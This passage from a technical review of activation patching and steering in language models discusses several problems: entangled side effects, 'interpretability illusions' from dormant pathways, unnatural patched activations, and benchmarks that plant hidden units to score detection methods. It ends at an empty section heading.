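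To predict these effects, the researchers reduced the model's ratings of ordinary stories to a map with a few dimensions and found the centre of each emotion on it. Steering towards one emotion tended to raise the ratings of similar emotions more than those of dissimilar ones, with a correlation of 0.65 between the size of the effect and the similarity of the two emotions' centres. The researchers call this measure "distance" in the text but "similarity" in the figure caption. Only "similarity" fits a positive correlation, because they observed that steering towards sadness raised nearby emotions such as anger more than distant ones such as happiness.

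The correlation of 0.65 may also include the effect of steering each emotion on that same emotion. Six emotions give 30 pairs of different emotions, or 36 if each is also paired with itself. For six story genres, the paper reports a correlation of 0.42 (p = 0.01). A standard two-sided test gives this p-value for 36 pairs but about 0.02 for 30, which suggests that the genre analysis paired each genre with itself. If the emotion analysis did the same, part of its correlation comes from the unsurprising fact that steering sadness changes sadness most.

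The coupling here plausibly mirrors a real one between emotions. The map summarises how the model rates unaltered stories, and its distances correlate closely with those from human ratings of emotion words (r = 0.93). A story that becomes sadder usually becomes less happy, just as a city moved to Japan is also in Asia. But we can't tell from this correlation whether the model infers low happiness from high sadness or stores both in one place.

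Correlations between concepts also can't explain every side effect in the study. Bigelow and colleagues repeated the experiment with a deliberately arbitrary set of concepts, including animals and magic. Steering these had weaker on-target and stronger off-target effects than steering emotions, and the map did not predict which concepts would move together.

Steering with probe weights at a single layer had no lasting effect, because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers had to add the weights across several layers. Steering with the difference between averages worked at one layer and disturbed the other emotions less, but its maximum effect on the target emotion was smaller. These results come from a small model with compressed weights. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also found emotion representations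 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model.

### Cultural values and the entanglement ratio

The World Values Survey polls people in many countries and provides a measure, independent of any model, of which values tend to go together. Researchers often summarise its results on two axes, traditional to secular-rational values and survival to self-expression values. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned survey questions into everyday dilemmas with two options and measured the probability that a model gave each option. They computed a steering vector for each axis from 300 dilemmas and tested it on 300 others, using versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with three to four billion parameters. They added the vector at four layers, with a multiplier of up to 0.6.

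Their entanglement ratio compares the two shifts that follow:

E = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended axis moved, and a ratio of 1 means that both moved equally. The ratio averaged 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. When the prompt also described a person from the target country, the ratios fell to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74.

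Across countries in the survey, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models' coupling mirrors this correlation. This is reasonable, since attitudes to abortion (first axis) and homosexuality (second axis), for example, often go together. The coupling also appeared when the researchers changed the prompt without steering, so it can't come from the steering vectors alone.

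However, these numbers don't establish the match, because a correlation of 0.474 and a ratio of 0.72 measure different things. If countries are equally spread on both axes, a country one unit higher on one axis is on average 0.474 units higher on the other. A model that reproduced only this relationship would have a ratio of about 0.47. The measured ratios are 52% to 71% higher, although an unequal spread would change the comparison.

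The ratio also ignores signs. If steering by one unit raises the other axis by 0.5 on half the dilemmas and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average side effect is zero, but the mean ratio is 0.5. A real positive correlation should make the axes move together, but the ratio doesn't show whether they did, or whether the intended axis moved the right way. In one test, the steering vector pointed towards self-expression, but Llama moved towards survival in all three domains (family, law and work).

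Dang and colleagues also report no baseline test with random directions. A random direction that moved both axes by similar amounts would typically give a ratio near 1, so 0.8 could reflect weak control of either axis as easily as a link between them. The researchers did find that text remained about as predictable as usual at a multiplier of 0.2, and that steering lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by only two to four percentage points. These results are evidence against a general breakdown, but they don't rule out a nonspecific effect on both axes.

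Some of the coupling may even come from the readout, which uses a factor analysis of the survey data to convert the model's average answers to ten questions into two coordinates. If a question has weight on both axes, changing its answer moves both coordinates, even in a model that handles every question independently.

### A real correlation leaves the mechanism open

Even if the coupling matched the survey exactly, the model might compute one axis from the other, as in Model B of the truth and sentiment table, or represent both with one variable, as in Model C. Training on correlated text could produce either arrangement. Steering can't distinguish these arrangements; doing so requires an interchange intervention with a well-chosen source input.

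Inputs that vary the concepts independently can also show whether a model confuses them without any intervention. Qwen2.5-7B confused morality with grammar in Cho and colleagues' sentences before any steering, so the steering vector cannot have created the confusion. The cultural and emotion studies lack such a test. Their models may keep the concepts apart when a text clearly separates them, and link them only when the text leaves room for inference or when steering disturbs the model.

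None of these studies steers a model along a truth direction and measures the effect on sentiment or moral judgement, or does the reverse, and none uses interchange interventions to test for a link between truth and either one. A link is plausible, because people often describe falsehoods with disapproving words such as "hoax" and condemn those who tell lies. A direction computed from ordinary true and false statements could therefore capture some of that disapproval. Steering with it might then make a model sound more approving even if the model represents truth and approval separately.

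## Can a patch give the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use?

A patch can mislead even when its direction carries only truth, with no disapproval mixed in. It may change the model's answer from "true" to "false", as intended, by activating a part of the network that does nothing when the model reads ordinary text. The experiment then looks like a success but reveals little about how the model normally stores truth, or whether it keeps truth separate from sentiment.

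### How two ineffective directions combine

Patching a direction changes the output only if the direction's value differs between base and source and the direction influences later layers. Makelov and colleagues show that these two properties can come from two unrelated components. One, which they call causally disconnected, varies with the concept, but later layers don't use it. The other, which they call dormant, can change the output but has almost the same value on every ordinary input.

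Suppose the activations at one site have two dimensions, a disconnected horizontal axis and a dormant vertical axis. True statements give the activation (2, 0) and false statements give (−2, 0). The later layers add the vertical coordinate to the log-odds of "true" and do not use the horizontal one. Since the vertical coordinate is 0 for every statement, this site normally contributes nothing to the answer, which the model computes elsewhere.

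Take a true statement as the base, a false one as the source, and the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2) as the direction. Then v·h_base = √2 and v·h_source = −√2, so the difference is −2√2 and

h' = (2, 0) − 2√2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −2).

The patch has turned a horizontal difference between the two statements into a vertical displacement, and the log-odds of "true" fall by 2. The more obvious exchanges at the same site do nothing:

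| What the researcher exchanges | New activation | Change in log-odds of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordinate | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Value along the diagonal | (0, −2) | −2 |

The diagonal has the largest effect of any direction in this plane. Patching along v, at an angle α to the disconnected axis, moves the activation vertically by cos α × sin α times the horizontal difference between the runs. This product peaks at one half, when α is 45 degrees. A method like DAS, which searches for the direction with the strongest intended effect, will therefore favour a direction with equal parts of the two components.

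A patch can produce exactly the expected answer through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues describe a small network that takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ normally carries the input to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing h₃ with its source value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Replacing the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the two patches cannot be distinguished by their outputs alone.

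### Why transformers contain such directions

Each transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 small, the MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a matrix, W_out, to compress the result back to 768. W_out must therefore send at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero. Changes within those dimensions, which make up at least three quarters of the space, don't affect the MLP's output.

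Suppose one component writes a concept into the residual stream and a later one reads it, while an MLP between them does not contribute to the task. The MLP still receives the concept as input, and its hidden activations usually vary with the concept, even in the disconnected dimensions, because the nonlinear function distorts the geometry only moderately. Since W_out can produce any vector in the residual stream, some hidden direction writes to the direction that the later component reads. Adding this hidden direction to a disconnected one that varies with the concept gives the diagonal from the example. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such a diagonal in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, whatever that MLP normally does.

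### Tests on names and facts

In their main experiment, GPT-2 small completes prompts like "Then, Mary and John had lots of fun at the store. Afterwards, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and contributes almost nothing.

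Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position signal in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful exchange would make the model answer "John". The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

They counted how often the exchange produced the wrong name. They also measured how much the logit difference between the two names fell, as a percentage of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

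| Part exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name produced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected component only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected component only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected component only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

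Exchanging the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but exchanging one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Removing the direction's disconnected component, which cannot affect the output on its own, eliminated about 70% of that effect. The direction's two components, disconnected and connected, had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the theory predicts.

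In the residual stream, the same removal reduced the effect by less than a tenth. Every direction there can be read by at least one later component, so the researchers defined the connected part as the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads can read. The DAS direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This is good evidence that DAS found the signal the model uses.

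To test whether the effect in the MLP depended on anything the MLP had learned, the researchers replaced its weights with random ones for the patch. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. Using a larger subspace didn't avoid the problem either, since exchanging 100 dimensions reduced the logit difference by 62%. When the researchers split each dimension into its connected and disconnected components and exchanged them separately, the reduction was only 17%. Exchanging them separately gives each component its own natural value, so variation in one can no longer shift the other.

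In a second experiment, they changed the facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalled. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a separate direction in an MLP to make the model give the second answer to the first question. These directions often produced the second answer, but they failed when their disconnected component was removed. Exchanging the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the disconnected component and 0.4 with the connected one.

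This result also bears on ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a simple change to one MLP's W_out. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that do not appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every one-direction patch in an MLP, there is an edit of this kind that has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. They also approximated ROME edits by interventions along single directions. Without the disconnected component, these interventions achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. A successful edit therefore does not show that the layer stored the fact.

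### Is the route inactive, or do two routes cancel?

The same evidence allows another interpretation. In the two-dimensional example, we can write (2, 0) as the sum of equal steps along two diagonals, one pointing up and one pointing down. Both steps vary with truth and affect the answer, but their effects cancel. The patch changes only one of them, so the effects no longer cancel.

Grant and colleagues give a small example. A network computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄ and decides by the sign of y. h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so the two cancel and h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Replacing only the base's h₂ with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer now matches the source's because h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel, although h₃ and h₄ have not changed. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation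 is unlikely in practice.

Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out cancellation for any particular MLP. They find it implausible as a general explanation, because it would require a balanced pair of signals in every MLP between two communicating components. The result with random weights supports their view, since those weights were never trained to produce balanced signals.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

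*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by researchers who had developed DAS, disputes both the concept and the evidence. It formally defines a direction as an illusion if exchanging it has a much larger effect than exchanging its connected component alone. It then applies this definition to h₃ in the small network that copies x, although h₃ is plainly the coordinate that carries the signal.

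The output there is 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected component of (0, 0, 1) is its projection onto (0, 2, 1), which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), does not affect the output. With base 1 and source 5, exchanging h₃ gives 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that exchanging only the connected component gives 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change. Under the definition, an obviously faithful direction therefore counts as an illusion.

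However, this number depends on the vector's scale. The formula for an exchange requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. If we rescale it to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the hidden activation changes by (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. The reply claims in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but this arithmetic shows the opposite.

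The small network is a poor test of the definition. Without rescaling, the misleading diagonal between h₁ and h₂ keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. With rescaling, the diagonal keeps its full effect, because the output depends on only one direction and exchanging that direction always copies the source's answer. So neither version identifies the direction the example was meant to expose. The experiment on GPT-2 small does not have this problem, because many directions in its MLP can affect the output.

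The reply's geometric point does not depend on the disputed calculation. Inputs make activations vary along certain directions, and nothing in training keeps those directions perpendicular to the dimensions that later layers ignore. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected component, so finding one is no reason to reject the direction. A more useful test is whether the connected component also varies on natural inputs.

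Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They count an exchange that produces the expected name in 4% of cases as a failure to find anything, and they reproduce the contrast with the residual stream, where an exchange produces it in 70% of cases. They warn that a fall in the logit difference can make a small change look large. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

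This warning is correct in general but does not fit this case well. The average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference would leave odds of about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one component at one token, even if it rarely reverses the answer. Several heads write and read the position signal, so no single component should be able to reverse the answer alone.

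The reply's own results also support the view that the MLP normally takes no part. In layer 8, exchanging a direction in the MLP's output never produced the expected name. The hidden activations affect the rest of the model only through that output, so if the hidden direction carried a signal the model normally uses, exchanging a direction in the output should have had some effect too. But the difference is only between 4% for the hidden activations and 0% for the output, so this adds only a little evidence.

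The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. A search with that much freedom will almost always succeed, so its success is not evidence of how the model stores locations. Makelov and colleagues, now with Geiger as a co-author, add in the conference version of their paper that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

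The original paper therefore shows that a patch can produce the intended effect through an activation that no input produces, and that this happens measurably in a real model on unseen sentences. The reply shows that a disconnected component does not by itself discredit a direction, and that the experiment on facts can't show how often careful users of DAS will be misled. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues would treat a substantiated case as an interesting discovery about latent causal structure. This is reasonable for claims about what the network could do, but not for claims about how it produces its ordinary answers.

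### Almost any exchange can leave the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues ask more generally how often interventions create activations that the model never produces on its own. They begin with exchanges of individual coordinates and prove that these never create such activations if and only if every value that occurs in one coordinate also occurs with every combination of values that occurs in the others.

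To see why, suppose no exchange ever leaves the natural region, and pick any value that occurs for each coordinate. Start from a natural activation that has the chosen first value. Replace its second coordinate with the chosen value, taken from another natural activation, and do the same for the remaining coordinates. Each step stays inside the region, so the final combination must be natural too. If the region is also convex (without holes or dents), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If it is a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, the exchange will leave the region for some pair of base and source, although many other exchanges may stay inside.

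Separability tests are especially likely to produce activations outside the natural region, because they recombine values. Suppose truth and sentiment each range from −1 to 1, but never differ by more than 0.5 in natural activations. Writing each pair as (truth, sentiment), take a natural source at (1, 0.8) and a natural base at (−0.8, −1). Patching the source's truth value into the base gives (1, −1), where the two values differ by 2. The more strongly two concepts are correlated in ordinary text, the more of the informative exchanges will fall outside the natural region. DAS has the same problem in its learned coordinates.

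Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in an experiment on how the model binds attributes to entities. For sparse autoencoders, they replaced the same model's activations with reconstructions, without changing any latent. For DAS, they repeated the Alpaca experiment from 2023. In each case, they calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural samples. They stress that this does not make the original conclusions wrong. The results do show that an intervention can control behaviour accurately and still produce unnatural activations.

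### Harm depends on the claim

Some departures cannot affect the answer. Let ψ stand for all the computation after the patch and X for a set of activations. The behavioural null space is the set of changes that this computation ignores:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

A departure of this kind does not undermine a claim about what the later layers do as a whole. Suppose a truth coordinate is near ±1 for short statements and near ±3 for long ones, and the later layers use only its sign. Swapping this coordinate between a short true statement and a long true statement creates a combination that never occurs naturally. But the sign stays the same, and so does the answer, so the departure does not count against the claim that the model reads truth from this coordinate.

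The same departure might invalidate a more detailed claim. A change can alter many of the terms that are added to compute the product of a matrix and an activation without altering the product, so conclusions about single weights would be unsafe. A change can also affect several layers and then disappear by the final layer. A researcher may make such a change deliberately, to show that it does not affect the network's output.

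Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or causes a dormant behavioural change, which has no effect in some contexts but alters the model's behaviour in others. How much the route matters also depends on the claim. An engineer who only needs the model to answer "false" may not care which route produces that answer, but someone testing whether the model keeps truth and sentiment apart needs the experiment to reveal the route.

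### A circuit in which the average patch fails

The paper builds a circuit small enough to check by hand. An activation with four coordinates feeds three ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. The two natural activations for class A average [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], and the two for class B average [0, 0, 1, 0.5], so the mean-difference patch from B to A adds [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

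| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched: [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
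| Either patched activation, projected: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch succeeds in both cases, but in case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The experiment would appear to confirm that the circuit uses the patched direction to detect class A, although it never does so.

One proposed safeguard is to project the patched activation onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural activations. Here the hull is the line segment from [1, 0, 1, 0] to [0, 1, 1, 0]. In case 1, projection removes the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the effect came from the patched activation lying outside the hull.

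Case 2 shows why this inference is unsafe. The patched activation is also 0.5 from the hull, and projection moves it to the same point and cancels its effect too. Yet only unit 1 responded to the patch, and it gave exactly the same output as for the first class-A activation, so no later layer could distinguish the patched run from a natural one. Projection fails here because it moves both activations to the average of class A, which the circuit doesn't assign to class A. A convex hull can contain many points that no input produces.

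In case 2, the effect follows the normal route from unit 1 onwards. But unit 1 responds partly because h₄ is 0.5, while h₄ is 0 in both natural class-A activations. The result would therefore support a claim about which unit leads to the answer "A", but not one about which coordinates normally activate that unit.

### A side effect that appears only in some contexts

An extension of the circuit adds a value c, which comes from the context, and a third class, C. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B:

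- Score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- Score for B = 0.25
- Score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

In case 1, the patched activation gives A and B a score of 0.25 each, and C a score of c − 0.5. The answer is A if c is below 0.75 and C if c is above 0.75. For natural activations, unit 3 is inactive and the highest of the other scores is at least 0.25, so the answer can be C only if c is above 1.25. (The paper puts this threshold at 1, but its formulas give 1.25.) When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the circuit answers C only because of the patch. If the researcher tests only contexts with c near 0, the test will not reveal this effect.

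The patched activation in case 2 has no such effect. It behaves like a natural class-A activation at every value of c, but projection would also have rejected it.

### What hidden routes do to a separability test

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers also add half of the vertical coordinate to the log-odds of positive sentiment. This connection has no effect on real statements, because their vertical coordinate is always 0. The diagonal patch makes that coordinate nonzero, so it lowers truth by 2 and sentiment by 1. This makes the two concepts look entangled, even though the model may well keep them entirely separate when it processes real statements.

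If the vertical coordinate affects only truth, the patch can lead to the opposite error. It changes truth and leaves sentiment alone, as Model A predicts for separate variables, but the network may still answer every ordinary statement from a single indivisible variable, as in Model C. Requiring the patch to change the first concept does not prevent this mistake, because the patch does change it, but by a route the network does not normally use.

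Training could favour such a route. When DAS uses Model A's labels for both concepts, its loss falls if truth changes while sentiment stays the same. If the network has one shared variable, exchanging it cannot produce this result, but an exchange through a hidden pathway might. The isolation loss that RAVEL introduced to keep other attributes fixed would also favour such an exchange. This risk follows from the method, but none of these papers tests whether it occurs.

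Patching the residual stream gives partial protection. For a given token, everything that earlier layers have computed passes through it, so Makelov and colleagues recommend it over the hidden activations of an MLP. RAVEL also swaps activations there. But Grant and colleagues measured three departures from the natural distribution, all in the residual stream, so patching there is not enough to keep activations within that distribution.

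A test can also miss a hidden pathway's side effects. If class C in the extended circuit stands for a change in the second concept, a test with c at 0 and 0.5 finds no off-target effect, but a test with c at 1 does. A test can just as easily miss a real dependence between the concepts, for example if truth affects the sentiment of warm statements but not of cold ones. Testing more contexts makes both easier to find, but Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context.

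## Can wrong-mechanism successes be detected?

Since nobody can test every context, researchers have looked for signs in the patch itself that the network used the wrong mechanism. One such measure is the distance between the patched activation and the activations that real inputs produce. It is easy to compute but gives only weak evidence of which mechanism produced the network's answer.

### Distance from natural activations

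Researchers use three main measures. The nearest-neighbour distance runs from the patched activation to the closest natural one. The local-component distance uses a few dozen natural neighbours. It finds the directions in which they vary most (their principal components) and measures how far the patched activation lies outside the flat space that these directions span. The Mahalanobis distance runs from the natural mean μ and scales each direction by how much natural activations vary along it:

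D = √[(h' − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural activations. If the activations have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a step of 1 counts as 0.5 along the first and 10 along the second.

None of these measures depends on the later layers. In the four-coordinate circuit from Grant and colleagues, both patched activations lie 0.87 from their nearest natural neighbour and 0.5 from the line through the two class-A activations, so no cutoff on either distance can separate them. Yet only the first gets its answer from a unit that is inactive on every natural activation.

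Nadaf (2026) turned this kind of check into a rule in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training. The library fits a mean and a covariance to a component's ordinary activations and flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. Nadaf describes this as a distance in standard deviations.

A cutoff of 2 makes sense in one dimension, where about 5% of normally distributed activations exceed it. In two dimensions about 14% do, and in ten dimensions about 95%. D² averages d for natural activations in d dimensions, so a typical distance is about √d. For one of the reward models Nadaf studied, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is about 64. The published formula doesn't correct for this, so unless the library's code rescales the distance, the rule would flag practically every activation, patched or not. It would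 be safer to set the cutoff from the distances of natural activations that were not used to fit the covariance.

The library then labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the reward by less than a tenth of the original difference between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise. This can identify departures that do nothing. But a successful patch is supposed to have a large effect, so the rule labels every flagged success pernicious, whatever mechanism it works through. Nadaf also credits Grant and colleagues with showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patch effects are spurious, but they did not measure that fraction.

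Grant and colleagues propose a check that involves the later layers. They project the patched activation onto the local principal components of natural activations from the intended class and treat the remainder, v, as the departure from those activations. They then add v to each of a set of natural activations and call the departure harmful if any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

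In their own circuit, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the first patch and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the second. Adding v to each of the four natural activations changes the score by at most 0.5 for the first patch and 0.25 for the second. Both patches therefore fail the check at any tolerance below 0.25 and pass at any tolerance of 0.5 or more. The check shows whether v can affect the output for at least one activation, not whether this particular answer depended on v.

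### Planting pathways to get known answers

Nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary language model worked through the normal mechanism, so there has been no way to score checks for wrong-mechanism successes. In a September preprint, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to existing models. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

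The experiments used two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention changes the residual stream at one token and succeeds if the model then prefers the source's answer.

A planted unit reads the activation in a later layer along a direction u and outputs

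a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to that layer's MLP and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. Suppose that highest value is 3.0, the standard deviation is 1, and b is 3.2. The unit then outputs 0 on every benchmark prompt, so the model answers them as before. If a patch raises u·x to 4.2, the unit switches on and shifts the log-odds between the two answers by about 3.

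Each modified model has 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can trigger them by overshooting. The other half read directions with hardly any natural variation. Liu and Chen varied where the units send their output:

- to the answer scores directly, as new units
- into one existing neuron
- into 64 existing neurons
- into 128 existing neurons, with each neuron held inside its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural

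To find out which route an intervention worked through, Liu and Chen repeat it with the planted units switched off. Suppose a patch gives log-odds of 4 for the source's answer with the units on and −1 with them off. The patch fails without the planted units, so the original result was a wrong-mechanism success. If the log-odds fall only to 1.5, the patch would have succeeded anyway, but the planted units supplied 2.5 of the 4. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated when the units supply more than half of the log-odds.

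### Wrong-mechanism successes can look more natural than genuine ones

Liu and Chen evaluate each check by AUROC, the probability that the check gives a randomly drawn wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly drawn genuine success. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-component distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of pathway, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. On the agreement task, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Mahalanobis distance, computed in 200 principal components plus a term for the remainder, scored erratically, from 0.28 to 0.82.

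Liu and Chen suggest that planted units let small, ordinary-looking changes flip the decision, while genuine successes often need larger ones. If so, the scores below 0.5 depend partly on how strong the planted units are, and it would be a mistake to treat small distances as suspicious.

How well the local-component distance performs also depends on which interventions are compared. When the researchers included failed interventions, the distance identified pathway-dominated ones fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.84 for the first three kinds of pathway. This is probably because very small interventions stay close to natural activations and are also too weak to trigger anything. But the distance was close to useless for deciding which successes to trust, which is what someone interpreting an experiment needs to know.

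### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the patch. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every MLP neuron after the patched layer, at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and its log-odds, LD.
3. Run the patched model again, forcing each of those neurons into its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
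4. Measure how much of the margin disappears, relative to a typical margin on natural prompts:

HPC = max[0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)] / median |LD_natural|

If the patch gives log-odds of 4, clamping reduces them to 1, and a typical natural margin is 3, then HPC is 1. The test requires natural prompts but not labels showing which interventions went wrong.

This procedure distinguishes the two patches in Grant and colleagues' circuit. On natural class-A activations, unit 1 outputs between 0 and 0.25, unit 2 between 0 and 0.5, and unit 3 always 0. The first patch gives outputs of (0, 0, 0.5). Clamping changes these to (0, 0, 0), which removes the patch's whole effect. The second patch gives (0.25, 0, 0), which is already within range, so clamping leaves it unchanged.

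Clamping can still miss unnatural combinations of values in the same circuit. Suppose a patch gave (0.25, 0.5, 0). Both active units are within their ranges, so clamping would leave the score of 0.75 unchanged. But these units never fire together on natural class-A activations, and 0.75 is higher than any natural score.

The table gives AUROC among successful interventions, as the range of averages across the four models and two tasks. One version of HPC clamps only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs. Another version first projects each later layer's activation onto the local principal components of natural activations for the same answer, then clamps.

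| Check | New units | One neuron | 64 neurons | 128 neurons, all within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-component distance | 0.21–0.60 | 0.26–0.59 | 0.23–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Check by Grant and colleagues | 0.65–0.87 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.64–0.86 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC, rarely active neurons only | 0.82–1.00 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, all neurons | 0.83–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.39–0.94 |
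| HPC, projection and clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping every neuron worked well whenever single units left their natural range, with scores from 0.82 to 1.00. These results are less impressive than they look, because Liu and Chen built the first three kinds of pathway to be detectable in this way. The test is nearly circular for new units. Their natural range is zero, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen call these cases sanity checks.

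In the last column, the informative one, range clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On Qwen's gender task it reached only 0.48, and no other check was reliably better than guessing. That result comes from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

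Scores from a single configuration are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC of range clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations. Three random seeds on the larger models gave the same overall pattern.

### A route that rejoins the normal one

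HPC cannot detect every kind of hidden route either, because it measures only what happens after the patch. For example, the misleading patch in Makelov and colleagues' number-copying network gave the right output, 5. Any later layers would receive a 5, just as they do when the input really is 5, so all their neurons would stay in range and HPC would be 0.

A check at the patched site works better here. The network's second hidden coordinate is 0 on every natural input, so the patch's value of 2 is easy to detect. Something similar may happen in GPT-2's MLPs, where the misleading patch works by writing to a direction that later attention heads normally read. Distance at the patched site and HPC can therefore each catch failures that the other misses, even though distance alone does badly on Liu and Chen's benchmark.

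### DAS tends to find the planted pathways

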